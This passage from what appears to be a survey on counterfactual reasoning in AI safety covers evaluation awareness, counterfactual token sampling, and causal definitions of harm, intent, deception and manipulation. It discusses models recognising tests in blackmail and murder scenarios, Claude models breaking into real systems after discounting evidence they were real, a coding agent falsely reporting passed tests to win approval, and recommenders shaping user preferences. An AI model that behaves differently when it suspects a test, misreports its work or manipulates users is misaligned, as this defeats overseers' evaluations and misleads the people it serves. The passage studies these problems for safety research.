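A monitor that never reports influence therefore scores 0, however rare influence is. Training raised the score by about 35 points, but accuracy rose by only about 2 points when the edited prompts were more varied questions written by a language model. The gains also did not carry over to cues that argued against an answer instead of for one. This suggests that the models learned to report particular kinds of influence more than influence in general.

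### Would a model behave the same outside a test?

Developers look for dangerous behaviour by putting models in invented scenarios. A model may behave differently if it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's reasons for withholding some results from its system card, or safety report, for Claude Haiku 4.5. The tests gave the model opportunities to commit blackmail, attempt a murder and frame someone for financial crimes. In all three scenarios, it often wrote that it might be in a test. Since the prompts where it didn't write this were close variants of those where it did, Anthropic expected that the model was aware of the test there too.

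If so, the data lacked overlap. The transcripts included no cases in which the model took the scenario to be real, so no analysis of them could have shown how it would behave if it did.

The problem has grown since. Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested, and that its internal representations could largely distinguish tests from real use, though the company had seen only modest effects on behaviour. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) tracks a related habit called verbalized metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or reward it. OpenAI cautions that a lack of observed failures does not show that the model is reliable in other settings.

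Researchers could try to measure the effect of awareness in three ways.

| Comparison | Level | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts that mention a test against those that don't | 1 | Extreme scenarios may both arouse suspicion and change behaviour |
| The same scenario with and without signs of a test | 2 | The model may still detect the test in some other way |
| The same scenario with and without steering against the internal signal for "test" | 2 | Steering may also change something else, such as general caution |

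Suppose developers remove the obvious signs of a test and the model behaves just as well as before. Either awareness of being tested makes no difference to its behaviour, or the model is still aware. To distinguish these, the developers need evidence that the edit reduced awareness, such as a probe reading. They also need to keep the rest of the scenario the same. Making a fictional company more realistic, for example, might make the harm look more serious, which could change the behaviour by itself.

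Steering is useful because it doesn't require knowing which words revealed the test. But researchers found the signal by contrasting prompts that may also have differed in other ways. Steering with random vectors of the same size would show whether any disturbance of this strength has the same effect.

With no randomness, either method gives a level 3 answer about a single run. To conclude that the model would have done the same if it had taken the scenario to be real, the developers also need an alignment map that identifies which activations amount to taking it to be real.

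Sometimes what looks like a test to a model has real effects. In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real. Partly because of such incidents, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, instead of very low, when it released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The incidents are evidence of what the models do to real systems when told that the systems are simulated, but they did not test the counterfactual in which the models are not told this.

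### Keeping the random draws fixed

To find out what a model would have written in a particular run if the prompt had been different, we have to change the prompt and keep the random draws the same. Suppose a model answers with a single token, either A or B. The probability of A is 0.6 with the original prompt and 0.4 with an edited one. If the model answered A to the original prompt, would it also have answered A to the edited one?

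Running the edited prompt again gives A 40% of the time, but this doesn't use what we learned from the first answer. Pearl's procedure would first infer the random draws behind that answer, then change the prompt and recompute. This requires knowing how the sampler, the part of the program that picks tokens, turns random numbers into choices.

The Gumbel-max sampler gives each token t a random number U_t from a distribution called the Gumbel distribution, then picks

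token = argmax_t (log p_t + U_t)

where p_t is the token's probability. The Gumbel distribution has exactly the shape needed for each token to win with probability p_t. With two tokens, only the difference D = U_A − U_B matters:

- Before the edit, A wins if D > log(0.4 / 0.6) = −0.41, which happens 60% of the time.
- After the edit, A wins if D > log(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41, which happens 40% of the time.

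Any draw that gives A after the edit would also have given A before it. Since the model answered A, its draw was among the 60% that give A before the edit. The draws that also give A after the edit are 40% of the total, so the probability that the model would still have answered A is 0.4 / 0.6 = 2/3.

Suppose a sampler draws a number V uniformly between 0 and 1. With the original prompt, it picks A if V is below 0.6. With the edited prompt, it picks A if V is 0.6 or more. These rules give A the correct probability in both cases, but no value of V gives A for both prompts.

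| Method | A before the edit | A after the edit | A after the edit, given A before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh draw | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Same draw, Gumbel-max sampler | 0.6 | 0.4 | 2/3 |
| Same draw, second sampler | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 |

The samplers have the same output frequencies, so no number of responses to the two prompts could distinguish them. The sampler's mechanism determines the counterfactual. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) and *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models* (Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues, 2024) both make this point about language models in general.

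Few programmers would write the second sampler. Chatzi and colleagues favour Gumbel-max because it has counterfactual stability: the choice doesn't switch to a token unless that token gains probability relative to the original choice. For example, if an edit had raised A's probability from 0.6 to 0.7, a model that answered A would certainly still have answered A. With two tokens, this property alone gives the answer 2/3. Other researchers have argued that counterfactual stability isn't appropriate for every application.

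If the question is about a model's own output, though, we can look at the sampler the model used instead of deciding which one is most reasonable. According to *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025), the default sampler in PyTorch, a widely used software library, is a version of Gumbel-max. Someone who has the weights, the sampler and the recorded draws can verify a counterfactual claim about the model's output by rerunning the model, although Joshi and colleagues call such claims "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision.

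### Rewriting a text with the same draws

Chatzi and colleagues tried this on stories. Llama 3 8B wrote about a Captain Lyra, who searches for a golden island and ends up alone. They changed her name to Maeve in the first sentence and had the model write the rest again. With fresh draws, the story diverged after a few words. With the original draws, it stayed the same for longer, but the name change alone still led to a different ending, in which Maeve is reunited with her lost love.

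Setting the same random seed at the start is not always enough, because changing the input's length can misalign the random draws. Chatzi and colleagues therefore saved the state of the random number generator at every position. Matching draws by position is still a choice, and if the new version of a sentence is one word longer, each later word receives draws that originally belonged to a different word.

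Often nobody has saved the draws. Ravfogel and colleagues show how to infer them from the text under the Gumbel-max model. At each position:

1. Draw a total score for the token that the model actually chose, from the distribution of winning scores.
2. Draw scores for all the other tokens, on the condition that they are lower.
3. Subtract the model's original scores (its logits), which leaves the random part.

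This does not recover the original draws, only a possible set of them, so repeating the procedure can produce different counterfactual texts.

They used this to look for side effects of editing a model's knowledge. One edit was supposed to move the Louvre from Paris to Rome. For 75 sentences that placed the museum in Paris, 54.6% of the counterfactual versions placed it in Rome and the rest still placed it in Paris. Other details changed too. In one sentence, the museum's founder became a pope and the date moved back two centuries. In sentences that began with unrelated text from Wikipedia, this edit and a similar one about koalas changed 10% to 15% of the text. The other methods they tested, including steering, changed more.

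The same calculation is less reliable when the model didn't write the original text. *Gumbel Machine* (2026) uses a language model as a stand-in for a student, recovers noise from the student's writing, and uses that noise to control how closely new text resembles the original. Students do not write by adding Gumbel noise to logits, so the new text is not evidence of what a particular student would have written, though the method may be useful for generating examples.

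### When the same token means something else

*Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) argues that reusing the draws can give the wrong kind of answer for agents. In its example, an agent in a game meets a bear and picks option 2, to hide. The counterfactual question is what the agent would have done if it had met a lion in the jungle, where option 2 is to face the lion. Gumbel-max makes the token "2" more probable because the agent chose it before, so the agent's cautious choice with the bear raises the predicted probability of a reckless one with the lion.

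They add a variable for what an action means, in this case whether it is cautious or courageous. Their method classifies the original action, predicts how cautious the agent would have been in the new situation, and favours actions that fit the prediction. On a text game and two writing tasks, the resulting counterfactuals preserved the meaning of the original actions better than token-based ones.

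Pona and colleagues acknowledge that this overrides the mechanism that produces the tokens. If we want to know what the program would have output with the same draws, the token-based answer is correct, even if it looks odd. The abstract version is better if we are using the agent to represent something with a stable character, such as a person in a simulation. But the abstract version also depends on someone choosing a suitable variable, and a different choice, such as whether the agent moves or stays still, could give a different prediction.

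### Comparing two models with the same luck

Shared draws can also reduce the number of samples needed to compare models. Suppose two models answer a question correctly with probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. A developer scores each answer 1 or 0 and estimates the average difference in scores, which is 0.2. With separate draws, the variance of the difference is 0.24 + 0.24 = 0.48. With the same Gumbel draws, the weaker model is never right when the stronger one is wrong. The difference is 1 in 20% of cases and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The developer therefore needs a third as many samples for the same precision.

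Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that they needed up to 75% fewer samples when very similar models shared draws. When they compared versions of Llama with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on computer science questions, they needed 40% fewer samples to reach one particular level of error. Sharing draws had almost no benefit for very different models.

The average difference in scores is a level 2 quantity, so sharing the draws changes only how many samples are needed to estimate it. But sharing the draws can change the win rate itself, because the share of comparisons in which one model's answer beats the other's depends on which answers are paired. In the example, the stronger model wins 36% of comparisons and loses 16% with separate draws, but wins 20% and loses none with shared Gumbel draws.

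With three or more models, this can change the ranking. Corvelo Benz and colleagues had GPT-4o judge responses to 500 questions. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model tied for first place with a compressed copy of itself when the draws were separate, but was ahead of the copy when they were shared. They argue that rankings based on separate draws may partly reflect sampling randomness.

But the new ranking depends on the sampler. If the two models in the example shared draws through the second sampler, each using a different rule, the stronger would win 60% of comparisons and lose 40%. Although the average difference would be 0.2 with any of these methods, the developer would have to justify using Gumbel-max to define the win rate. Users normally receive separate draws, so separate draws are appropriate for predicting how often they would prefer one model's answer.

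### Counterfactual fairness

Chatzi and colleagues also used shared draws to study bias. They had Llama 3 8B generate census records for 114 fictional people, then changed each person's sex and regenerated the later entries. Men and women had the same median income in the original records. But changing men to women left most of their incomes the same or lower, and changing women to men left most of theirs the same or higher. These counterfactuals are about fictional people, and the program that generated them can be rerun.

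For real people, researchers use a definition called counterfactual fairness, which Kusner and others introduced in 2017. A prediction is fair to someone if it would have been the same had she belonged to a different group. Let S be the group, X her other features and Ŷ the prediction. For every possible prediction y and every other group s′, the definition requires

P(Ŷ_{S←s′} = y | X = x, S = s) = P(Ŷ_{S←s} = y | X = x, S = s)

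Ŷ_{S←s′} is the prediction she would have received if her group had been s′. Both sides are conditional on her actual features, so this is a level 3 requirement.

Suppose a lender approves anyone who earns at least 42,000 a year, without looking at gender, and rejects a woman who earns 40,000. Changing the gender on her application makes no difference. But suppose that being a man adds 5,000 to a person's income in her profession. If she had been a man, she would have earned 45,000 and received the loan, so the decision was counterfactually unfair. Suppose instead that gender doesn't affect income, and male applicants earn more only because men on low incomes rarely apply. Her income would then have been the same if she had been a man, so the decision was counterfactually fair. The lender's records could look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a causal model of the applicants.

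In *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026) aim to improve counterfactual fairness without specifying a causal model in advance. They study a transformer that makes predictions from tables of data. Their method creates an edited copy of each person's record, uses activation patching to find the layers through which the sensitive feature affects the prediction, and steers the activations to reduce that effect. They report improved fairness on several prediction tasks.

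Anderson and colleagues edit the records in two ways. The first changes only the sensitive feature, such as the gender on the loan application. The second also uses a language model with 8 billion parameters to change any other features that the sensitive one would have affected. The method therefore still relies on a causal model, the one implicit in the language model's answers. They acknowledge that the success of the steering depends on this causal model. They check the edited records against causal relationships estimated from the data with an algorithm called LiNGAM, but LiNGAM relies on its own assumptions, including that there are no hidden confounders.

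Their formal statement of the goal compares P(Ŷ | do(S = s′)) with P(Ŷ | S = s). The first is a level 2 quantity, the second is level 1, and neither refers to a particular person. The experiments come closer to the definition because they compare each record with its own edited copy. But a comparison is a counterfactual about the person, and not just about the network, only if the language model changed the right features by the right amounts. The researchers ran the language model at a temperature of 0.7, so it could propose different edits for the same person on different runs, and the network might be fair to her under one edit and unfair under another.

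## Which safety concepts cannot be defined without counterfactuals?

Counterfactual fairness is a level 3 requirement, and the Causal Incentives Working Group argued that harm and intent are level 3 concepts too. Whether they are depends on how researchers define them. The same question arises for deception and manipulation.

### Harm as a loss compared with a default

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted philosophical account, on which an action harms a person if she would have been better off without it. They make this precise by choosing a default action ā for comparison. If an agent took action a and the outcome was y, the harm is

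h(a, y) = Σ_y* P(Y_ā = y* | a, y) · max(0, U(ā, y*) − U(a, y))

U is the person's utility, and y* ranges over the outcomes she might have had under the default. The probability depends on what actually happened to her, which makes this a level 3 quantity. The maximum leaves out cases where the default would have been worse for her, which count as benefits instead.

We can apply this to the indifferent and divided raters by changing what the variables mean. Let Y = 1 mean that a patient survives and X = 1 that a doctor gives her a drug, with no drug as the default. In the first model, Y = U, so the drug makes no difference and harms nobody. In the second, Y = X xor U. Patients with U = 1 would survive without the drug but die if they take it, so giving it to everyone harms half the patients and saves the other half. In both models, survival is 50% in every experiment, with or without the drug.

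Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm equals the difference in expected utility between the action and the default. Here expected benefit minus expected harm is 0 − 0 in one model and 0.5 − 0.5 in the other, so it is 0 in both. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between harming nobody and harming half of its patients while saving the rest.

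Their example compares two treatments for a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. Under either treatment, 80% of patients survive. But half of the patients killed by treatment 2, or 10% of all patients, would have recovered untreated, whereas treatment 1 kills no one.

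A trial would not reveal this difference, because the survival rates alone are compatible with either treatment harming anywhere from 0% to 20% of patients. The figures of 0% and 10% come from the description of how the treatments work and the assumption that the allergy is independent of whether a patient would have recovered untreated. If only patients who would have died untreated had the allergy, treatment 2 would harm nobody.

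To make an agent avoid harm, Richens and colleagues subtract a penalty from its utility:

V = U − λh

The larger λ is, the more benefit the agent requires before it will risk harm. Penalising harm differs from penalising risk. In one example, Alice has invested $80 and expects an average return of $100, with a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that penalises harm makes the trade once λ exceeds about 12. An assistant that penalises variance never makes the trade, however strong the penalty, and will cancel the investment to avoid market swings that it did not cause.

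They also calculated doses of aripiprazole, an antipsychotic drug, from a model that other researchers had fitted to trial data. In this model, a dose slightly below the one that maximised average improvement reduced expected harm by 90% and average improvement by only 2%. The 90% figure depends on how the model relates one patient's responses to different doses, an assumption that could not be checked against the trial data.

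### Can an agent avoid harm without counterfactuals?

Richens and colleagues prove that training an agent on human feedback that penalises harmful choices cannot replace these calculations in every environment. They call an objective "factual" if it is the average of a score J(a, x, y) that depends only on the action, the context and the outcome. A reward model is an example. They call an action strictly harmful if another available action has at least as much expected utility and causes less expected harm.

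According to their theorem, for any factual objective there is some change in how outcomes arise after which maximising that objective leads to strictly harmful actions. This is true even if the agent retrains on unlimited data from the changed environment. The proof makes these assumptions:

- The agent takes a single action, and no hidden confounder affects both the action and the outcome.
- There is a default action, which may depend on the context.
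- In some context, the user's utility depends on the outcome for the default and at least two other actions. For any two of these, the best outcome of one is better than the worst outcome of the other.

A version of the coin models shows why. Suppose an agent must choose between drugs A and B, and the survival rate is 50% with A, with B and with no treatment. In one world, A has no effect, while B saves the patients who would have died and kills those who would have lived. In another world, the effects are swapped. The statistics are the same in both worlds, so any factual objective ranks the drugs the same way in both. If it ranks one drug higher, that drug harms half the patients in one of the worlds. If it ranks them equally, it gives the agent no reason to avoid the harmful one.

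In this example the agent can't choose the default, and the proof restricts the agent's options in a similar way. Without this restriction, an agent whose objective was always to take the default would never be useful, but it would also never be strictly harmful, because the default causes no harm by definition.

The theorem does not establish how likely the bad changes are. Its comparison with the harm-averse agent is also uneven. Richens and colleagues prove that the penalised utility V is never a strictly harmful objective, but computing V requires the true structural causal model of the changed world. A harm-averse agent that knew only the survival rates could not choose correctly between drugs A and B either. The theorem therefore shows that an agent needs to know the mechanisms to avoid harm reliably, and changing its objective does not supply that knowledge.

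When the model is unknown, Richens and colleagues suggest penalising the most harm that the experimental results allow. If survival is the only thing that matters, this upper bound is the smaller of the survival rate under the default and the death rate under the action. Penalising it limits the harm an agent can do for a given benefit. But in their example the bound is 20% for both treatments, so the agent would still have no reason to prefer the one that never kills anyone.

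### A rival definition, and the choice of default

*A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) objects that someone can be harmed even if she would have been no better off otherwise. In an example from the philosopher Ben Bradley, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before a flaming cannonball hits his body. He would have died anyway, but the heart attack still seems to have harmed him.

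Their definition has two main conditions. The person's utility must be below a default utility, and the event must have caused this outcome instead of a better one. To test for causation, we may hold some variables at their actual values. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he was already dead. If we hold fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. Richens and colleagues reach the same answer in such cases by counting only the harm that occurs through chosen causal paths.

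The definitions give different harm rates for the two treatments. In *Quantifying Harm* (2022), Beckers, Chockler and Halpern calculate that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%, while Richens and colleagues calculate 0% and 10%. Beckers and colleagues take being cured as the default and compare each treatment with every alternative, including the other treatment. Treatment 1 fails to save 20% of patients, and treatment 2 would have saved 80% of those, which gives 16%. Treatment 2 kills 20% of patients and counts as the cause of all those deaths, even for patients who would otherwise have died of the disease.

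Critics argue that if the default is no treatment, then a hospital that treated nobody would harm nobody, which is absurd. Richens and colleagues reply that the default is only a baseline for a particular question. No treatment is a sensible baseline for asking what side effects a drug has, while standard treatment is better for judging a doctor who neglected her patient.

Richens and colleagues also give counterexamples to the rival definition. In one, a soldier is drowning and an officer decides not to swim out to him. One enemy sniper would have shot the soldier if the officer had tried, and another shoots him because the officer doesn't try. The soldier would have died either way. But the rival definition counts the officer as having harmed him, because a rescue would have succeeded if we hold fixed the fact that the first sniper did not shoot.

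The list of alternatives can matter as much as the default. Beckers and colleagues describe a self-driving car that will hit a stationary car in eight seconds. Its maker assumes that a driver needs ten seconds to take over, so the car steers into a safety fence and injures its passenger, Bob. The maker compares this with doing nothing, which would have injured him more seriously. Bob says that if the car had alerted him, he could have avoided both collisions. Under their definition, the car harmed Bob whichever alternative is used, but the maker can argue that the alternative was worse only if alerting Bob is left off the list.

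The same problem arises when a chatbot refuses to answer a medical question. Refusing can harm the user if the default is the advice a competent doctor would give, but not if the default is refusal. Experiments might show how the user's health would probably have differed if the chatbot had answered, but people who choose different defaults could agree about that and still disagree about what she was entitled to expect. Both definitions therefore need a judgement about norms as well as level 3 information about a particular case.

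### Intention and deception

An agent can cause an outcome without aiming at it. Ward, MacDermott and others (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by asking whether the agent would still have had reason to act if the outcome had been guaranteed. Let π be the agent's policy, π′ an alternative, and X_π the value that an outcome X would take under π. Leaving out some conditions for cases with several intended outcomes, the agent intends to influence X if, for some alternative,

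E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π′, with X held at X_π]

In other words, the alternative would have been at least as good for the agent if it had got the same X for free.

Suppose a chatbot whose utility is the user's rating agrees with the user's mistaken opinion. Agreeing earns an average rating of 0.9 and keeps the conversation short, while a candid reply would earn 0.6 and make the conversation longer. If the rating were going to be 0.9 anyway, a candid reply would be just as good for the chatbot, so it intended to influence the rating. If instead the conversation were going to be short anyway, a candid reply would still earn only 0.6, so the short conversation was a side effect.

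In general, this definition is at level 3, because it combines the value X would have had under one policy with the utility from following another, under the same background factors. Ward and others use it to infer the intentions of reinforcement learning agents and language models from their behaviour. A simple test would be to tell a chatbot that the rating is already fixed and see whether it becomes more candid, but this shows its reasons only if it believes what it is told. An agent can also act on false beliefs about the world, so the counterfactuals that reveal its reasons have to come from the world model it acts on, which developers cannot observe directly.

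Deception adds beliefs to intention. Ward, Belardinelli and others (2023), in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, say that one agent deceives another about a proposition if three conditions hold:

- It intentionally causes the other agent to believe the proposition.
- The proposition is false.
- It does not believe the proposition itself.

Under one behavioural definition of belief, an agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that the proposition was false.

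A coding agent might report that all its tests passed when one failed. If it misread the results, it made an honest mistake. If its instructions require a fixed template that includes the words "all tests passed", the report is misleading, but the agent may not have been trying to influence anyone's beliefs. If it wrote the words to get the user to approve its work, it was deceptive. The report is identical in all three cases, so a count of false reports would not distinguish them. Without a counterfactual, we can check only whether the report is false.

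In their experiments with language models, the goal that could motivate deception was being judged truthful by an evaluator. They also derived conditions on causal diagrams under which deception is possible, and used these conditions to reduce deception in reinforcement learning agents and language models.

Parts of the definition are easier to test in a model than in a person. Developers can give the coding agent a log in which the test passed, keep everything else the same, and see whether its behaviour changes. They can't do the same with the user, so they can only estimate how often such reports create false beliefs on average.

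### Incentives to influence people

Someone worried that a system will manipulate its users may want to know, before it acts, whether it has a reason to. Causal influence diagrams represent such reasons by adding an agent's decisions and utilities to an ordinary causal diagram. In *Agent Incentives* (2021), Everitt, Carey and others say that an agent has an instrumental control incentive over a variable if it could change its expected utility by changing that variable alone. This is possible only if the diagram has a path from the decision, through the variable, to the utility. In the example of Mr Jones's lawn, such a path ran through the greenness of the grass but not through the newspaper.

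Checking for a path requires only the diagram. Applying the definition of an incentive is harder, because it requires knowing what the utility would be if the variable took the value it would have had under a different decision while everything else followed from the actual decision. Estimating how strong an incentive is can therefore be a level 3 problem even when ruling one out is not.

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, use this kind of quantity to train agents. The developer marks some parts of the world, such as a user's preferences, as "delicate", meaning that the agent should not use them as a means to its goal. Training then rewards only the effects that do not pass through them. Let H be the user's preferences and ā a default action. The agent chooses the action a that maximises

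E[U under a, with H held at H_ā]

H_ā means the preferences the user would have had under the default.

For example, suppose a recommender system can show ordinary or provocative videos. Users rate the ordinary ones 6 on average. They would rate the provocative ones 5 with their current preferences, but 8 after a month of watching them, because the videos change their taste. A system that maximises ratings will choose the provocative videos. Under the path-specific objective, the provocative videos score only 5, so the system chooses the ordinary ones.

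This removes the incentive to change users' preferences but does not guarantee that the preferences stay the same. If people with unchanged tastes rated the provocative videos 7, the system would show those videos and change people's tastes as a side effect. Richens and colleagues point out that a path-specific objective still does not account for harm, and suggest combining it with their penalty. The developer again has to choose a default, since a user's preferences will change in some way whatever she watches.

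### Do decisions need counterfactuals at all?

*Causal Inference Without Counterfactuals* (Dawid, 2000) argues that making decisions does not require counterfactuals. Someone deciding whether to take a drug needs to know how likely each outcome is with and without it, and how much she values each one. All of this is available at level 2 (intervention). Level 3 (counterfactual) adds information about how her outcomes with and without the drug are related, but she will only ever experience one of them.

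Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, agree that even data from randomised trials cannot reveal this relation. Besides the two models of the drug with 50% survival either way, an analyst could choose a third in which a patient's outcomes with and without the drug are independent. The drug would then harm a quarter of patients, and no trial would contradict this model. *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models* (2025) proposes a way to write down the choice of model separately from the parts that experiments can test, so that readers can see which conclusions depend on it.

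The disagreement has practical consequences in medicine. As Beckers and colleagues recount, Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the usual rule that a doctor should treat a patient if treatment raises the average chance of recovery. That average effect equals the probability of benefit minus the probability of harm. Scott Mueller and Pearl want to give harm more weight, which would mean treating only if

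P(benefit) > (1 + λ) · P(harm)

This is the usual rule when λ = 0, but with a larger λ, doctors may have to withhold a treatment that would save more people than it kills.

One reply to Dawid is that people care about how an outcome came about. Richens and colleagues say that doctors systematically favour treatment 1, although the survival rates are identical, because a doctor who gives treatment 2 sometimes kills a patient who would have lived. This is a reason to value counterfactuals, but it does not provide a way to learn them. If only the number of survivors matters, Dawid's conclusion follows.

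Level 3 differences can also indicate that better decisions are possible. In the model where the drug saves half the patients and kills the other half, a test for U would let doctors give it only to those it saves, and everyone would survive. In the model where the drug does nothing, the test would be useless. Dawid can accept this, because although the counterfactual gives doctors a reason to look for U, once they can measure it, an ordinary trial within each group provides all the evidence they need, and that evidence is at level 2.

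His argument is weaker for questions about the past. Dawid himself separates the effects of causes, such as what a drug will do, from the causes of effects, such as whether it killed a certain patient. Courts, insurers and incident investigators must answer the second kind of question, and they can't use a rule for choosing future treatments to decide who deserves compensation.

James Robins and Thomas Richardson have a narrower objection, which applies to path-specific objectives. Estimating the value of provocative videos to users whose preferences had developed under the default usually requires an assumption that connects two worlds. The assumption is that how a user would rate those videos if she had certain preferences is independent of the preferences she would have had under the default. In *Alternative Graphical Causal Models and the Identification of Direct Effects* (2010), they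 object that no experiment on the treatment as a whole could check such assumptions. They suggest dividing the treatment into parts that someone could change separately, such as the nicotine and everything else in a cigarette. The direct effect is then the result of an experiment with, for example, nicotine-free cigarettes.

### Which counterfactuals can an experiment sample?

In *Counterfactual Realizability*, Raghavan and Bareinboim (2025) work out the limits of this approach. They call a counterfactual distribution realizable if some sequence of physical actions would produce samples from it. Realizability differs from identifiability, which means that the distribution can be calculated from other evidence and assumptions. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) notes that a counterfactual can also be defined exactly without being realizable.

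The main assumption is that a person, or any other unit of study, can go through each causal process at most once. A patient who has taken a drug can't go back and not take it, and if she tries again later, her body may have changed. But an experimenter can sometimes give different processes different values of the same variable.

One example is an AI system that issues speeding tickets from traffic camera footage. Auditors suspect that it penalises certain car colours. Colour could also affect the tickets indirectly, because other road users may react to a red car in ways that change its speed. The auditors want to know how often the system would issue tickets if it saw a red car that had been driven as a blue one. They can find out by recolouring the cars in footage of blue cars to red, which changes the system's input but not the driving. This gives direct samples of a level 3 quantity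 that a trial with randomly assigned cars would not determine.

Raghavan and Bareinboim give a general test for whether an experiment can sample a counterfactual distribution. They trace back everything the counterfactual depends on. If the same variable appears twice under different conditions, no experiment can sample the distribution. Otherwise, an experiment can, provided the experimenter can change each variable separately for every process it feeds into.

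| Question | What one person would have to provide | Can an experiment sample it? |
|---|---|---|
| How do people who would choose one option fare under another? | Her natural choice, and her outcome under an assigned one | Yes, if someone records her choice before overriding it |
| What is the direct effect of colour on tickets? | The ticket for a red car, with the driving of a blue one | Yes, if colour can be changed for the camera alone |
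| Does a drug kill people who would have lived? | Her survival with the drug and without it | No |
| Would a patient who went untreated and died have lived with the drug? | Her actual death, and her survival with the drug | No |

Harm, as Richens and colleagues define it, is in the third row. Raghavan and Bareinboim prove that no experiment can sample the same outcome under two different treatments, whatever the causal diagram. This supports Dawid's scepticism in the case that matters most for harm, although their other results refute the general claim that level 3 is beyond experiment.

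Influence on preferences is more promising. A developer could give users the default videos for a month, then show them the provocative ones and ask for ratings. The users' preferences would have developed under the default, so their ratings would be samples of the quantity used in the path-specific objective. This works only if the default videos affect the ratings through preferences alone. If they also made users tired of the app, for instance, the ratings would partly reflect that.

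Raghavan and Bareinboim also show that sampling counterfactuals can improve decisions. In a simulated example, a social media user wants to stay within a daily time limit, while the platform exploits her hidden preferences. Each evening she chooses between her phone and her computer.

| Strategy | Evenings within the limit |
|---|---|
| Follow her inclination | 65% |
| Choose the device by its average effect | 70% |
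| Note her inclination, then choose the best device for someone with that inclination | 75% |
| Also log in on a random device to see which adverts appear, then choose | 80% |

Dawid could reply that her inclination and the adverts are just things she observes before deciding. Raghavan and Bareinboim answer that an ordinary learning algorithm that treated them as extra context did much worse, because it ignored how they were related. The dispute is partly about what to call the information, since both sides agree that she can collect it.

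A second simulation concerns two models that screen college applications, one for admission and one for financial aid. The college wants to know whether an applicant who was admitted but refused aid would still have been refused if the aid model had perceived her race differently. When developers trained the models to satisfy level 2 approximations of the requirement that perceived race make no difference in such cases, nearly half of 1,000 simulated classifiers still showed an unfair difference of more than 5 percentage points. The developers could measure the counterfactual itself by changing the name on the application separately for each model, and classifiers trained on that measure nearly always met the requirement. The example assumes that only the name reveals an applicant's race, and like all the paper's results, it requires a causal diagram.

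Developers can rerun software under a second condition with the same saved inputs and random draws, which they can't do with a person. They can also rerun a simulated user, and so calculate harm exactly within the simulation. How well the simulation shows whether a real user would have been better off depends on how closely she resembles the simulated one, including in how her outcomes under the two conditions are related. No experiment on real users could confirm that part of the resemblance.

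## Does evidence from a higher level give stronger safety guarantees?

A safety guarantee is a bound on how a system will behave in a specified set of situations, derived from stated assumptions. Suppose a developer draws 3,000 prompts at random from last month's traffic, and the chatbot gives no dangerous answers. If the true failure rate on such prompts were 0.1% or more, this would happen less than 5% of the time, so the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. This bound will hold next month only if the prompts come from the same distribution and the graders recognised dangerous answers.

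All of this evidence is at level 1 (association). A level 3 (counterfactual) result might show that, for a single prompt that jailbroke the chatbot, a certain change to the activations would have made it refuse. The level 1 evidence gives the stronger guarantee here, because the level 3 result, even if exact, puts no limit on how the chatbot will respond to any other prompt.

### Three gaps between evidence and guarantee

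Suppose another developer finds a direction in a chatbot's activations that seems to represent harmful requests. She wants to promise that strengthening this direction will make the released chatbot refuse such requests because it recognises them as harmful. Her promise could fail in three ways.

| Gap | In this example | What would close it |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence is from too low a level | A probe shows that the direction is stronger on harmful requests, but nobody has changed it | An experiment that changes it |
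| The quantity is not identifiable | Steering raises refusals, but the direction could represent harmfulness or general caution | Evidence or an assumption that rules out one of these |
| The result does not carry over | Steering works in English conversations, but customers will use the chatbot to write code | Tests on coding requests, or a reason to expect the same effect there |

Moving up a level closes only the first gap. Joshi and colleagues cite studies in which probes failed under distribution shift, steering vectors were badly calibrated on unfamiliar inputs, and edits to a model's knowledge reverted when someone paraphrased the question. The probes provided level 1 evidence, and steering and editing provided level 2, but all three had trouble with new conditions.

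The second gap often comes from an unstated assumption. Lin and Liu give the example of studies that find a concept with a probe, ablate it, and assume that the ablation removes the whole concept. If some of the concept remains, the model may still be using it even though its behavior hasn't changed.

### When does a result carry over?

Transportability is the theory of when a causal effect measured in one setting determines the effect in another. Researchers draw a causal diagram, mark the variables whose mechanisms may differ between the settings, and work out whether the existing data are enough. In the simplest case, the settings differ only in how common each value of some variable z is:

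P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) · P*(z)

The star marks the new setting. Suppose steering makes a chatbot refuse 95% of harmful requests in plain language and 60% of those disguised as code. If 90% of the harmful requests in the tests were in plain language, the overall refusal rate was 91.5%. If only half are in plain language after release, the formula gives a rate of 77.5% without another experiment.

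She assumes that steering works equally well on each kind of request before and after release. If attackers start disguising requests more cleverly, the 60% may no longer be correct. If they switch to a kind of request the tests didn't include, such as text hidden in images, the formula has no value to use, because the data lack overlap.

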